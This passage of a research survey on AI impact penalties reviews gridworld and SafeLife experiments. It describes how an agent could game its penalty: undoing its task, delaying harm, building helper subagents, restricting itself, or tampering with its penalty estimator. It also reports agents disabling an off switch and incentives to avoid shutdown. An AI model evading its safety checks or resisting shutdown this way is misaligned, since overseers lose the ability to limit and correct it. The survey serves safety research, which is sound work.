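The experiment is much better evidence about baselines, and about counting gains, than about which abilities to measure. The relative reachability agent used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, and AUP failed the same tasks when it used those settings, so the table doesn't show that auxiliary rewards work better than reachability. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tasks if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains.

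The off-switch result also depends on what the penalty counts and how shutdown works in the task. Krakovna and colleagues ran the same task with the inaction baseline and likewise found that agents left the switch alone if the penalty counted gains, but disabled it if relative reachability or AUP counted only losses. Shutdown ends the episode in this task. They note that the finding does not carry over to Leike and colleagues' off-switch task, where an interruption freezes the agent in place.

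### Why did random auxiliary rewards work?

Turner and colleagues gave AUP no information about boxes, people or vases. By default they used 30 auxiliary rewards, each of which assigned every state a random number between 0 and 1, but five were enough.

The 28-state walled room from the previous section helps explain why so few random rewards can be enough. Jamming the box in the corner makes 21 of the states unreachable, so there is a three in four chance that a random reward's best state is lost. When that happens, jamming the box lowers how much of that reward the agent can achieve. With five independent random rewards, the chance that all of their best states remain reachable is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

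This supports the idea that abilities rise and fall together, but only for accidents that rule out a large share of the possible states. Breaking one cup in a city rules out very few of the states needed to achieve a random goal.

### When exact calculation runs out

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* tests how an impact penalty performs as environments get larger. Krakovna and her co-authors reused the sushi and box tasks and added a task with a vase on the shortest path, as well as puzzles in which the agent collects coins with boxes in the way. The next table gives the average number of times per episode that the agent interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect.

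| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For keeping the starting state reachable | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| Future tasks, with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| Future tasks, with reference agent, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

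Keeping the starting state reachable helped only with the vase, the one task the agent could finish without doing anything irreversible. The future-task reward with a reference agent prevented every accident wherever Krakovna and her co-authors could calculate it exactly, but with three boxes the exact method ran out of memory. A small neural network that estimated the values still worked, but it left about a third of the damage.

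These results are also fairer than the 2018 ones in one respect, because a designer without a hidden score could set the weight on future tasks the same way the researchers did. They set it as high as they could while the agent still earned full reward on its current task, or at least 90% of it with the neural network.

Griffin and colleagues also tested their distance-impact penalties in gridworlds in 2022. They found that the penalties prevented side effects while still letting agents complete their tasks.

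### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. Under these rules, a small disturbance can spread far. The agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying adjacent cells, and earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. The grid also contains fragile green patterns, which do not affect the reward.

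The hidden side-effect score compares the arrangement of green cells at the end of an episode with the arrangement that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. It measures how many cells would have to move, and how far, to turn one arrangement into the other. A perfectly safe agent scores 0. Unlike the hidden score in the box task, this score is itself an impact measure with an inaction baseline, restricted to the cells the experimenters care about. Good performance in SafeLife therefore shows that a penalty matches another impact measure, which is weaker evidence than a match with an independent account of what people want.

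Wainwright and Eckersley first tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, and tested the agents on 100 fixed levels of each type. The penalty helped a little in levels where nothing moved by itself. When the task was to remove red cells, a penalty weight of 1 lowered the damage from 27% to 19% of the maximum, but also lowered the share of the task completed from 76% to 70%.

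The same penalty failed badly on levels with *spawners*, which keep producing yellow cells at random. With a weight of 0.5, disruption of the yellow patterns rose from 9% to 91%, because the agent destroyed new growth to bring the grid back towards its starting state, the same failure as in the sushi problem. On levels where the agent only had to find the exit, even a weight of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing damage to the green patterns.

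### AUP in SafeLife

Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli took AUP from worlds with dozens of states to SafeLife, which has billions. Their paper, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, explains that an agent in a world that large would need far too much experience to learn Q-values for purely random rewards. The researchers therefore had the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw. They then trained a neural network to compress each view of the grid into one number, and used that number as the single auxiliary reward, without choosing it to protect green cells.

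The agent then spent a million steps learning Q-values for this reward, and the remaining 3.9 million learning its task with the AUP penalty. The baseline agent used the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

| Task | Damage, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |
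| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

AUP prevented the smallest share of damage, only a quarter, when the task was to remove red cells. The simple penalty on changed cells prevented much more damage there, although it earned less reward. It also caused less damage than AUP in the building task with more green cells. In both tasks, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so counting changed cells comes close to counting damaged green ones. In the task with spawners, the agent with the simple penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward, while AUP had one of its best results. Real environments constantly change on their own, so the task with spawners is probably the most informative of the four.

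The size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers tuned their settings on the first task in the table, where AUP also reduced damage most. When they repeated that task with the same settings in a second experiment, just over half the damage remained, compared with 27.8% in the first. In their data, the results seem to depend on which levels the computer happens to generate.

The main experiments tested the agents on the same eight levels used for training. The second experiment partly makes up for this by including agents that met a new level in every episode. In that experiment, even the worst AUP setting caused less damage than using no penalty.

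The finding about random rewards also held only partly in SafeLife. Adding auxiliary rewards reduced side effects in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife one worked well and four or eight worked worse. This surprised the researchers, who did not explain it. They also tried an auxiliary reward based on a random compression of the agent's view instead of a learned one. It cut damage by 48% on the levels with spawners but helped only slightly on the other three tasks. A single auxiliary reward was enough in SafeLife mainly when it was learned from the agent's own experience.

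### Later tests

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) trains one agent to be safe in SafeLife, then penalises a second agent for choosing actions with different probabilities from the first. This method matched task-specific penalties on both reward and safety, and the safe agent could guide others on new tasks without being retrained. But the safe agent learns from SafeLife's side-effect score. Wainwright and Eckersley had warned against training on that score, because an agent could learn to satisfy the test without learning to avoid side effects in general.

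Few researchers have since tested a general impact penalty in a world larger than SafeLife. Recent work has mostly changed the method or reused the old tests. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, for example, adjusts the penalty weight while the agent runs. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications* reuses five of the 2017 gridworlds and adds text versions of them, such as a database migration. Some newer experiments penalise breaking stated rules instead of impact in general. In *RLVP* (2026), this cut a small language-model agent's harmful actions to about a sixth.

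### Weak agents and chosen accidents

The SafeLife agents were poor players. Those that Wainwright and Eckersley trained had no memory and could get stuck walking in loops when they met an obstacle. The 111% in the AUP results also suggests poor play. A penalty could not raise a perfect player's task reward, so the unpenalised agent must have been playing well below its best. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli suspect that the penalty happened to help the agent learn.

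SafeLife's damage figures are harder to interpret because its score includes damage from agents' mistakes as well as from a badly specified reward. Lindner and colleagues attribute a side effect to a badly specified reward only if it would still happen with an optimal policy. Some of the improvement in SafeLife may have come from agents making fewer mistakes.

Weak agents were also unlikely to find ways to lower the penalty without preventing damage, so Goodhart's law had little chance to take effect. The gridworld agents often found the best available policy, but their environments allowed very few policies.

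Training is another obstacle outside a simulation. AUP restrains the agent only after it has learned, so the agent can still make damaging mistakes while learning. In the 2019 gridworlds, it explored at random for 4,000 episodes. A household robot trained this way would break many vases before learning to avoid them.

The experimenters also knew in advance which accidents to look for. Each gridworld task contains one kind of accident, and most of these destroy options, as when a box gets stuck or a vase breaks. Relative reachability and AUP both measure this loss of options. None of the tasks includes a harm that leaves the agent's options unchanged, such as reading somebody's private letters.

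In 2022, Turner and colleagues tried to make their evaluation of AUP depend less on the choice of a single side effect. They graded it in the gridworlds against several hidden objectives, including one that rewarded reaching the goal and punished the side effect, and its exact opposite. This tests whether the agent can still serve whichever objective turns out to be right. They had to use small worlds because SafeLife is far too large for the exact calculations this grading requires.

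Impact penalties are meant to prevent accidents that nobody anticipated, which a test cannot include. With the stepwise inaction baseline, for example, agents using relative reachability or full AUP passed every task in both comparisons. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* then described a simple case that neither comparison had included. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase, but the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to close the door.

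## How can an agent keep its penalty low and still do harm?

An impact measure is a proxy for harm, so Goodhart's law applies to it. An agent with an impact penalty looks for the plan with the best balance of task reward and measured impact. Between two harmful plans that earn the same task reward, it therefore favors the one whose harm the measure misses.

### When a penalty is worse than none

Suppose an agent has 1,000 plans for completing a task, all equally good according to its specified reward. Of these, 999 do slight damage, which the impact measure records correctly, and one does severe damage, which the measure misses entirely. Without a penalty, the agent has no reason to prefer any plan and might pick the severe one about once in a thousand times. Adding the penalty makes it pick that plan every time, because it is the only one with no measured damage.

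A slightly wrong penalty can make an objective worse than it would be with no penalty. A perfect penalty would improve a badly specified objective and would only somewhat reduce performance on a well-specified one. But if the penalty misses some kinds of harm, adding it steers the agent towards them. This is a serious fault in a safety measure, because designers reasonably expect that adding one will at least do no harm.

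Something similar has already happened in the sushi task and on SafeLife's levels with spawners, where some penalties caused damage that agents without a penalty mostly avoided.

One response is to optimize less. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* describes *quantilization*, Jessica Taylor's proposal that the agent pick at random from its best few percent of actions instead of always taking the best one. If the agent in the example picked at random from its ten best plans, it would choose the severe one a tenth of the time. But such an agent still sometimes takes harmful actions, including ones that an impact measure would have registered.

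Designers can also make the measure harder to game by adding variables. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the difficulty to grow quickly with the number of variables, because a plan has to satisfy every constraint at once. They are less confident about comparing only the overall shapes of two probability distributions, because an AI might match the baseline's shape and still steer the world towards the outcome that suits its task.

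Researchers have found most of the known gaps by hand, in imaginary grid worlds with only a few squares. They have proposed repairs for nearly all of these gaps, but one repair often reopens a gap that another repair had closed.

### Undoing the job

In the conveyor belt task, the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking a vase off the belt, and an episode lasts 20 steps. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the inaction baseline counts an unbroken vase as impact. Suppose the penalty for this is 0.5 per step. If the agent takes the vase off at the first step and then leaves it alone, its penalties total 10 and it ends with 40. If it puts the vase back on the belt after two steps, its penalties total 1 and it ends with 49.

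Changing the penalty weight does not help. The agent scores more by putting the vase back on the belt whenever the weight is above zero, and if the weight is very high, it never takes the vase off.

According to Lindner and colleagues, the problem arises because designers usually reward an agent for completing a task but not for the task's consequences, even though those consequences are usually why people wanted it done. The problem would be much worse in medicine, where an agent might be rewarded for curing a patient who would otherwise have died. Each day the patient stayed alive would then be a departure from the baseline, so the agent could lower its penalty by letting the patient die after all.

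Krakovna and colleagues explain that, under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back because it has already been penalized for moving it.

But the same baseline also removes the agent's reason to close the front door on the way to the shop. When the agent opens the door, a rollout predicts that the wind will break the vase inside, and the agent incurs a penalty. Closing the door doesn't remove that penalty, and leaving it open adds no further penalty, because the vase now also breaks in the baseline, where the agent does nothing. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, as AUP does, the agent can even incur a second penalty for saving the vase.

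The next table shows this with an invented penalty of 10 for each predicted change to the vase. The table leaves out any penalty for moving the door, and under the inaction baseline, the penalty applies once, at the end.

| What the agent does | Stepwise baseline, losses only | Stepwise baseline, gains and losses | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the door open | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Closes the door | 10 | 20 | 0 |

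*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* therefore recommends the inaction baseline, which brings back the problem on the conveyor belt. Victoria Krakovna, writing on the forum as Vika (2020), treats the choice of baseline as a trade-off in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. Designers always want to penalize delayed effects, but they only sometimes want to prevent offsetting.

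Lindner and colleagues suggest that offsetting is harmful when the agent undoes a consequence of completing its task, such as the vase being whole, and useful when it undoes something it did only as a means, such as opening the door. None of the usual baselines makes this distinction.

Krakovna and her co-authors proposed allowing all offsetting and rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete. In the conveyor belt example, a reward of 1 for every step that the vase is safe would outweigh the penalty of 0.5. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore damage in the rewarded states. Many tasks also have no moment of completion. And an agent that is rewarded for as long as the task stays complete has a new reason to avoid shutdown.

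They propose using a causal graph, which shows what causes what in the agent's environment. The agent would not be allowed to interfere with the effects of reaching the goal, but it could undo its other effects. This requires a correct graph and a task with a recognizable goal state, and they do not know how to extend it to other tasks. They conclude that offsetting is "still an unsolved problem".

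### Stopping other people's changes

In interference, unlike offsetting, the agent prevents changes that people or nature would have made. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives a formal test for it. The test removes the task reward, leaving only the side-effect part of the objective. The agent should then have no reason to depart from the baseline policy, which is usually to do nothing. If some other policy scores higher, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

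The paper applies the test to a world with two states, which could stand for food on a plate and food that somebody has eaten. If the agent does nothing, the person eats the food, irreversibly. The agent can prevent this by holding on to the plate. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no reference agent, a reward for being able to do future tasks gives the agent an incentive to hold on to the plate unless tasks that need the food gone are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need the food. Almost any natural choice of future tasks would therefore lead the agent to interfere.

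The reference agent removes the incentive. In a world without chance, the real agent can earn no more on a future task than the reference agent would earn alone. An agent that does nothing earns this maximum on every task, so no other policy can do better. The proof does not cover worlds with chance.

The same problem affects methods that do not look like impact penalties. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded for empowerment would also interfere, because other people's irreversible actions can reduce its options. Shah and colleagues' method infers what people want from the starting state, and Krakovna and colleagues expect it to lead to interference too if the environment changes by itself.

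A test can also miss the problem by accident. The unreachability penalty passed the sushi task with the starting-state baseline, although other measures failed with that baseline. The agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's choices.

Comparing the agent with inaction means it isn't penalized for harm that would have happened anyway, like the spilled coffee in the car on the winding road. Lindner and colleagues add that even the full inaction baseline has this flaw if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* accepts the flaw because its baseline represents what happens by default rather than a safe course of action.

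### Harm that arrives later

Inaction rollouts catch the falling vase that a one-step comparison misses, but they create difficulties of their own.

An agent can lower its penalty by delaying the harm. In the averaging formula of Krakovna and colleagues, the penalty for a permanent loss that begins *k* steps from now is $\gamma^k$ times the penalty for the same loss beginning now. With a discount factor of 0.99, a vase that breaks in 50 steps carries 61% of the full penalty, and one that breaks in 500 steps carries less than 1%. So if an agent can finish its task sooner by weakening a bridge, it gets a lower penalty if the bridge falls next month instead of tomorrow. The designer can reduce this incentive by raising the discount factor, but the agent then has to predict much further ahead, where its predictions are usually worse.

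The other difficulty is that the rollout assumes the agent will stop acting. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In reality it would prepare for its landing, but in the rollout it does nothing after leaving the ground, so it is penalized for a bad fall that would never happen. A robot surgeon would likewise incur a large penalty for starting an operation that it would have finished safely, because in the rollout it stops after the first cut and the patient bleeds to death.

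Lindner and colleagues suggest predicting what the agent will do next instead of assuming that it stops. That would help the surgeon. But the agent's actions and its penalty would then depend on each other, so a designer would have to work out both together. The agent would also avoid the penalty for a dangerous first step whenever it wrongly predicted that it would put things right later.

### Building a helper

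The objection that most directly threatens AUP concerns *subagents*, which are agents that the original agent builds. In the forum post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong argues that AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent can leave the harmful work to a subagent.

Armstrong's main example is a robot on a grid with two buttons. The robot earns its task reward when any robot presses the blue button. The only auxiliary reward comes the first time any robot presses the red button. The robot starts eight moves from the red button, next to parts it can assemble into a second robot. Closeness to the red button represents power that the designers do not want the robot to gain.

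With the stepwise inaction baseline, the robot can avoid the penalty completely. It builds the helper without legs, programs it to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever suits the task, and attaches the legs last. None of this changes how quickly the robot could press the red button, because its fastest option is still to walk there itself, so the penalty stays at zero. The robot then does nothing for the rest of the episode. Doing nothing never incurs a penalty under this baseline, so the penalty does not restrain the helper.

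Inaction rollouts restore some restraint. If the agent does nothing after building the helper, its behaviour matches the rollout, so the helper cannot behave well in the prediction but badly in reality. The result is much like using the inaction baseline from the moment the helper exists.

But the inaction baseline also has a loophole. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. At the start, the robot's ability to press the red button is worth $0.9^8$, or 0.43. If the robot walked to within one move of the button, that value would rise to 0.9, for a penalty of 0.47. If the penalty weight is high, the robot therefore has to take a long detour to the blue button. But a helper can take the short route past the red button without any penalty, because the first robot is still eight moves from the red button.

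This works only if the first robot gives up control of the helper. If the helper would obey a shout of "go south", the first robot could get the red button pressed almost at once, and its penalty would rise. The helper also must not press the red button itself. So the penalty still has some effect, but it now limits what the helper actually does, which is a weaker constraint than limiting what the agent could do.

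A penalty on losses is much harder to escape. Suppose the robot has to give its own legs to the helper. It can then no longer reach the red button itself, so it is penalized unless the helper would go there when ordered. Armstrong concludes that helpers mostly defeat AUP's limit on gaining power, but not relative reachability's limit on losing options. This is a problem for AUP, which counts gains to stop agents from becoming too powerful to correct.

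Full AUP counts both gains and losses, so the robot needs a helper that it controls to exactly the right degree. For example, the helper could promise to press the red button on request but always stay eight moves away from it. Armstrong compares this with carrying a bank card and little cash. In the extreme case, a powerful helper locks the robot in a box and promises to obey it in circumstances that will never arise.

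The robot can also do this without a helper. AUP's penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. If the robot only needs to walk straight, it can disable its ability to turn while walking. It can then walk past the red button without any penalty, because it can no longer turn towards the button.

How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Armstrong argues from examples on small grids, each with one auxiliary reward. With many auxiliary rewards, the helper would have to keep the first agent's ability to achieve each of them close to the baseline. Armstrong replies that a capable agent in a rich environment would also have far more ways of doing this. And it would only have to reduce the penalty below what it would incur by acting alone.

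### Can designers rule out helpers?

The simplest reply is to forbid the agent to build other agents. *Tackling the subagent problem preliminary analysis*, another forum post, explains that this is difficult because an imperfect definition of a subagent gives the agent a reason to build one that the definition doesn't cover. Armstrong makes a related point by comparing a helper to a boulder rolling past the red button. Momentum prevents the boulder from stopping there, just as its program prevents the helper, so it is hard to say why only the helper should count as an agent.

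Another option is to penalize any increase in anyone's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one reader considers removing AUP's comparison with doing nothing, and points out that the agent would then have an incentive to stop people from becoming too good at those goals. A formula that does not distinguish people from helpers either misses the helpers or leads the agent to interfere with people. The reader concludes that a robust measure would need more detailed information about the environment, much as people use complicated rules to decide whether parents are responsible for a vase their son breaks.

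Turner disagreed in the same discussion, arguing that simple measures had already scaled well to complex environments and that responsibility was a distraction. The SafeLife results support the first claim for accidental damage, but those agents played too poorly to show what happens when an agent can build a helper.

A further repair drops the auxiliary rewards and penalizes the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own task reward. An agent usually gains power in order to do its task better, so gaining much useful power should raise the penalty. But careful timing can defeat this too. Suppose the agent needs ten turns to build a powerful helper. It programs the helper to delay the agent for one turn before helping if the work finishes on time, and to help at once if the work finishes a turn late. At every stage, continuing to build then leaves the agent no better off than pausing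 for a turn, so the penalty is zero.

This repair also gives up the original purpose of an impact penalty. Breaking a vase on the way across a room usually makes an agent no better at its task, so the agent gets no penalty for it.

Measures based on the state of the world rather than the agent's abilities avoid the loophole. In coarse-graining, for example, designers compare a long list of facts about the world with and without the agent, so a change counts whether the agent or its helper makes it. But these measures still don't account for whether anyone can undo the change.

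### Small changes that add up

A penalty calculated separately for each step can stay low while an agent gradually makes a large change. AUP divides each change in ability by the value of doing nothing at that step. If a single action multiplies an agent's auxiliary Q-values by 100 compared with waiting, the penalty is 99, before multiplying by λ. If the agent instead takes actions that each raise the values by 1%, it needs 463 of them to reach the same level. Each has a penalty of 0.01, so the total is about 4.6, or about a twentieth of the penalty for the single action.

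Measuring against the inaction baseline would count the whole increase, because that baseline does not change as the agent acts. But an agent with this baseline may again undo its task.

The problem is harder when the steps belong to different systems. Suppose 1,000 pumps each take a thousandth of the water in a lake, and the fish die when half the water is gone. Each pump has its own impact penalty, measured against a world in which only that pump is off. The fish die in that world too, because the other 999 pumps still drain the lake. So no pump is penalized for the fish's deaths, even though the pumps together kill all the fish.

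Armstrong and Levinstein recognize that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact even if none does alone. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and to what those others produce. This should remove any reason for the AIs to work together to produce a large effect.

However, this indifference does not limit what the AIs do together unintentionally. Armstrong and Levinstein's paper uses it to get a large effect on purpose. In their example, people want to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth with a laser. One AI calculates the laser's horizontal aim and another its vertical aim. Each AI considers only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so the AI's answer has little impact. In reality both are on, and the laser hits the asteroid.

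The people in this example chose and wanted the combined effect, but the method would not have prevented one that nobody wanted. The method also would not work for robots that can see each other, because each would have to act as if the other were off while watching it move. Armstrong and Levinstein consider extending the approach and find that low impact when a system is off need not mean low impact when it is on. For example, a rule under which nothing happens if the system is off, but a nuclear war starts if it is on, is low impact if one considers only the worlds where the system is off.

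They call their remedy a patch for one particular problem. They warn that people stop patching an idea "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe", which may happen long before the idea is safe.

### Changing the way the penalty is calculated

In most proposals the agent calculates its own penalty from its own predictions. Armstrong and Levinstein consider an AI that changes the part of itself that makes those predictions. If every plan then appeared to have the same effect as doing nothing, the penalty would disappear even though the AI's actual impact would be no smaller.

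One reply is that an AI committed to low impact would not tamper with the module that calculates its penalty, because it would want its future versions to have a low impact too. Whether this holds depends on how the designers define the penalty. If they define it as whatever number the module will produce, the AI can get the lowest penalty by tampering with the module. If they define it as the difference the AI makes to the world, according to its present estimator, tampering would score badly, because the AI would predict beforehand that its future self would go on to have a large impact.

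Armstrong and Levinstein want an abstract definition of the estimator, not one that amounts to "the output of that box over there", because an AI could physically alter the box. They aren't fully reassured by this, since some of the estimation may happen elsewhere, for example in the software that prepares the AI's inputs. Changing that software could change the penalty without touching the estimator.

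They also raise a more general problem. The penalty depends on the AI's own probability estimates, so it is not a utility function, which would give a fixed score to each way the world could turn out. They argue that such goals are unstable and that an agent with one will try to change it, but they leave open what the goal would become.

An agent may also change its estimator for good reasons. Lindner and colleagues note that an advanced system may find a better way to represent the world, and its designers would then lose control over how much detail the penalty takes into account. But if the designers freeze the estimator, the agent's planning may keep improving while its penalty calculation does not.

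Armstrong and Levinstein count the voter's breakfast as low impact because nobody can predict its effect on the election. Suppose the frozen estimator gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning whatever the voter eats, while the agent's better planning model gives the candidate a 90% chance if the voter eats apricots. The agent can then swing the election by serving apricots, without any penalty. To prevent this, the penalty has to use predictions at least as good as those the agent plans with.

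### The state of the repairs

| Failure | Measures affected | Status of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Offsetting | Measures with an inaction baseline, if the task's consequences count as impact | The stepwise baseline prevents it but also prevents useful offsetting, such as closing the door |
| Interference | Measures with a starting-state baseline; future-task rewards without a reference agent | The inaction and stepwise baselines prevent it in simple tests; the proof for future-task rewards excludes chance |
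| Delayed effects | Measures with a stepwise baseline | Rollouts catch many of them but need a good model, discount distant harm and assume the agent freezes |
| Subagents and self-restriction | Mainly AUP and other penalties on the agent's own gains in ability | No general repair; penalties on losses hold up better |
| Accumulation | Stepwise penalties; separate penalties for many systems | The inaction baseline helps with one agent; for many systems there is only a partial patch |
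| Changes to the estimator | Any penalty that the agent calculates itself | An abstract definition helps, but nobody has shown that it is enough |

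## Can impact be defined without saying what people value?

An agent can do harm without gaming its penalty. If the penalty measures only the size of a change, the agent may choose a small, deadly change over a large, harmless one. This threatens the main attraction of low impact, the hope that designers can specify it without describing what people value.

### A small amount of poison

Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and whose reward is proportional to the plant's output. It can choose among many reactions, each with its own mix of waste. To protect the surroundings, the designers penalize the mass of waste released, compared with a baseline in which the plant is not running. The numbers in the next table are invented.

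| Choice | Production | Waste | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction A | 100 | 2 kg, toxic | 100 − 2λ |
| Reaction B | 100 | 50 kg of oxygen | 100 − 50λ |
| Plant off | 0 | None | 0 |

With no penalty, the two reactions tie. With any λ between 0 and 50, the system chooses the toxic one, and above 50 it shuts the plant down. No value of λ makes it choose the harmless reaction, because λ scales the whole penalty without changing which waste counts as worse.

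The designers could fix this by counting each kilogram of toxic waste as a thousand kilograms and each kilogram of oxygen as zero. But they would then be telling the system which changes people object to.

The same penalty discourages good surprises. If the system found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost, Lindner and colleagues would want it to do so, but the penalty would give it a reason not to. They accept that very good surprises may be unlikely. Preventing one is also a milder fault than releasing poison, since people lose only a benefit they weren't expecting.

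The choice of baseline can depend on values too. Switching off is a reasonable safe default for the plant, but not for a moving car. Designers could use expert knowledge to write a safer default, such as slowing down and pulling over, but this still requires the easy value judgement that a stopped car is better than a crashed one. Lindner and colleagues warn that writing such defaults can take a lot of time and isn't always feasible, and they regard safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem.

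### Similar events that matter differently

Krakovna described one of Armstrong's examples to Filan (2021), in which a robot is on course to knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Probably nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the owner may mind a great deal if it is special in some way. Nobody can get the same water back in either case, so reversibility doesn't distinguish the two. Krakovna was not sure how good the example was, but agreed that a useful measure would probably need some information about human preferences.

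Filan raised a similar problem, using weather as the example. A butterfly's wingbeat may change the weather all over the world a year later, and this probably shouldn't count as a side effect, but deliberately steering a hurricane into a major city should. Armstrong and Levinstein would separate the two by whether somebody could have predicted the effect. Predictability does distinguish these cases, but people are also indifferent to many effects that are easy to predict. The forum post *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* points out that every change is irreversible, so irreversibility can't explain why a measure should protect the vases in a room and not its convection currents. It concludes that designers have to classify some features of the world as important, using a definition that captures something of human values.

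Krakovna has also worried that in the real world, impact measures would mostly respond to things like heat and the positions of air molecules. Designers could limit the agent's perception so that every arrangement of air molecules looks the same to it. But people can't see some poisonous gases, so an agent limited to human senses might miss a change that matters a lot.

Turner replied that AUP avoids the problem with air molecules because the version meant for the real world defines its auxiliary goals over the agent's observations and actions, not over the state of the world. This may remove a lot of irrelevant detail, but it gives the agent no information about which of the remaining details people care about.

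### Shah's trilemma

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, turned this concern into a general argument. He wanted an impact measure to be objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent every catastrophe) and useful (the AI can still do worthwhile work). Shah thinks it is hard for any measure to have all three properties, and expects that a measure that is objective and safe will be much less useful.

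It is easy to design an impact penalty that has two of these three properties: objectivity, safety and usefulness. A penalty of zero is objective and useful but not safe. If the task is worth at most 1, a penalty of 2 for doing anything at all is objective, and safe as long as inaction is safe, but it is not useful because the agent never acts. A penalty based on a complete account of human values could be safe and useful, but designers who had such an account would hardly need a penalty.

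Shah's best example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the leading human players of the board game Go. If people had valued human superiority at games above almost everything else, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, even though the program and its physical effects could have been the same. An impact measure with no information about values has to treat the two cases alike, so it either forbids a harmless program or allows a catastrophe.

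Turner answered that people could still switch the program off and go back to winning, so it would not have destroyed their ability to get what they wanted. A single defeat would destroy that ability only if it ruined everything forever, and Turner thought human goals are not like that. Another participant suggested that some might be like that, such as the goal of never causing an instance of extreme suffering. Turner doubted that people hold this goal so absolutely, and said an impact measure should keep bad events recoverable rather than prevent all of them.

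This reply is plausible, but it relies on a fact about human values: people can usually recover from a loss if they keep their options. The measure therefore assumes something about values, though the assumption is very general and takes far less work to specify than a list of everything people care about.

Turner also asked critics to name a catastrophe that would have little objective impact. Paul Christiano described a world in which increasingly powerful AI speeds up change until people can no longer understand or steer it. People would also want AI to help them make large changes, such as better institutions and agreements to avoid dangerous technologies. Christiano asked in what sense the bad outcome involves more impact than the good one.

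Shah admitted having no proof of the trilemma. Turner warned that people had often declared problems with impact measures impossible when they just couldn't see how to solve them. Shah and Turner came close to agreeing that anyone who proposes a measure should explain how it gets around the argument.

### Impact as a change in what people can get

Turner gave a fuller answer in *Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), a series of posts under Turner's forum name. Turner asks why some things seem like a big deal to people, and uses the answer to redefine impact. In Turner's definition, an event has an impact on someone if it changes how well they can get what they want, which Turner calls their *attainable utility*.

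On this definition, a huge physical change may have no impact. If something rearranged stars that nobody could ever reach, people would lose nothing. Learning something can also change a person's plans without having an impact. A taxi driver who doesn't care where the next trip goes will drive differently after hearing the address, but is no better or worse off.

Turner distinguishes two kinds of impact. An asteroid strike has *objective impact*, because it ruins almost every goal. *Value impact* depends on what an agent cares about. If robots cared only about collecting pebbles, and all their pebbles turned into worthless blocks, it would be a disaster for them but hardly matter to anyone else.

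AUP can detect a good deal of objective impact through its auxiliary goals, but it has no direct way to detect value impact. In the chemical plant example, if poison gets into the river, the people downstream can no longer drink from it or fish in it, which is a large impact on them by Turner's own definition. But the system that runs the plant can still do almost everything it could do before, so its AUP penalty may be close to zero.

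Designers could instead penalize changes in what people can achieve, but to calculate people's attainable utility exactly, the agent would need their utility function, which designers cannot write down. Shah also objected that if the penalty counted gains as well as losses, the AI would never help people do anything. If the AI's own abilities are supposed to stand in for people's, AUP should have the same problem.

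Turner replied that AUP does take account of what people want, through their control of the off switch. If people are likely to shut an agent down for doing something, then doing it threatens the agent's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals and so raises its penalty. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid whatever people would shut it down for, even though nobody has told it what they value.

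Shah was pleased with this feature but thought it captured only some of what people want. If an asteroid were about to wipe everyone out, for example, approval would not let the AI stop it. Shah also argued that the more AUP relies on approval, the less it counts as independent of values. For the plant, approval helps only if people would notice the poison, trace it to the system and shut the system down. A slow poison that nobody tests for would still carry almost no penalty.

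### Learning from the state of the world

If a measure needs some information about values, the agent might be able to collect it. Shah and colleagues developed a method called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, which uses the state of the room when the robot arrives. They assume that somebody, whom they call Alice, has already been acting there for a while and usually chooses actions that serve her goals. For each set of goals she might have, the robot calculates how probable it is that she would have left the room as it is now:

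$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{past paths}} p(\text{path ending in } s_0 \mid \theta)$$

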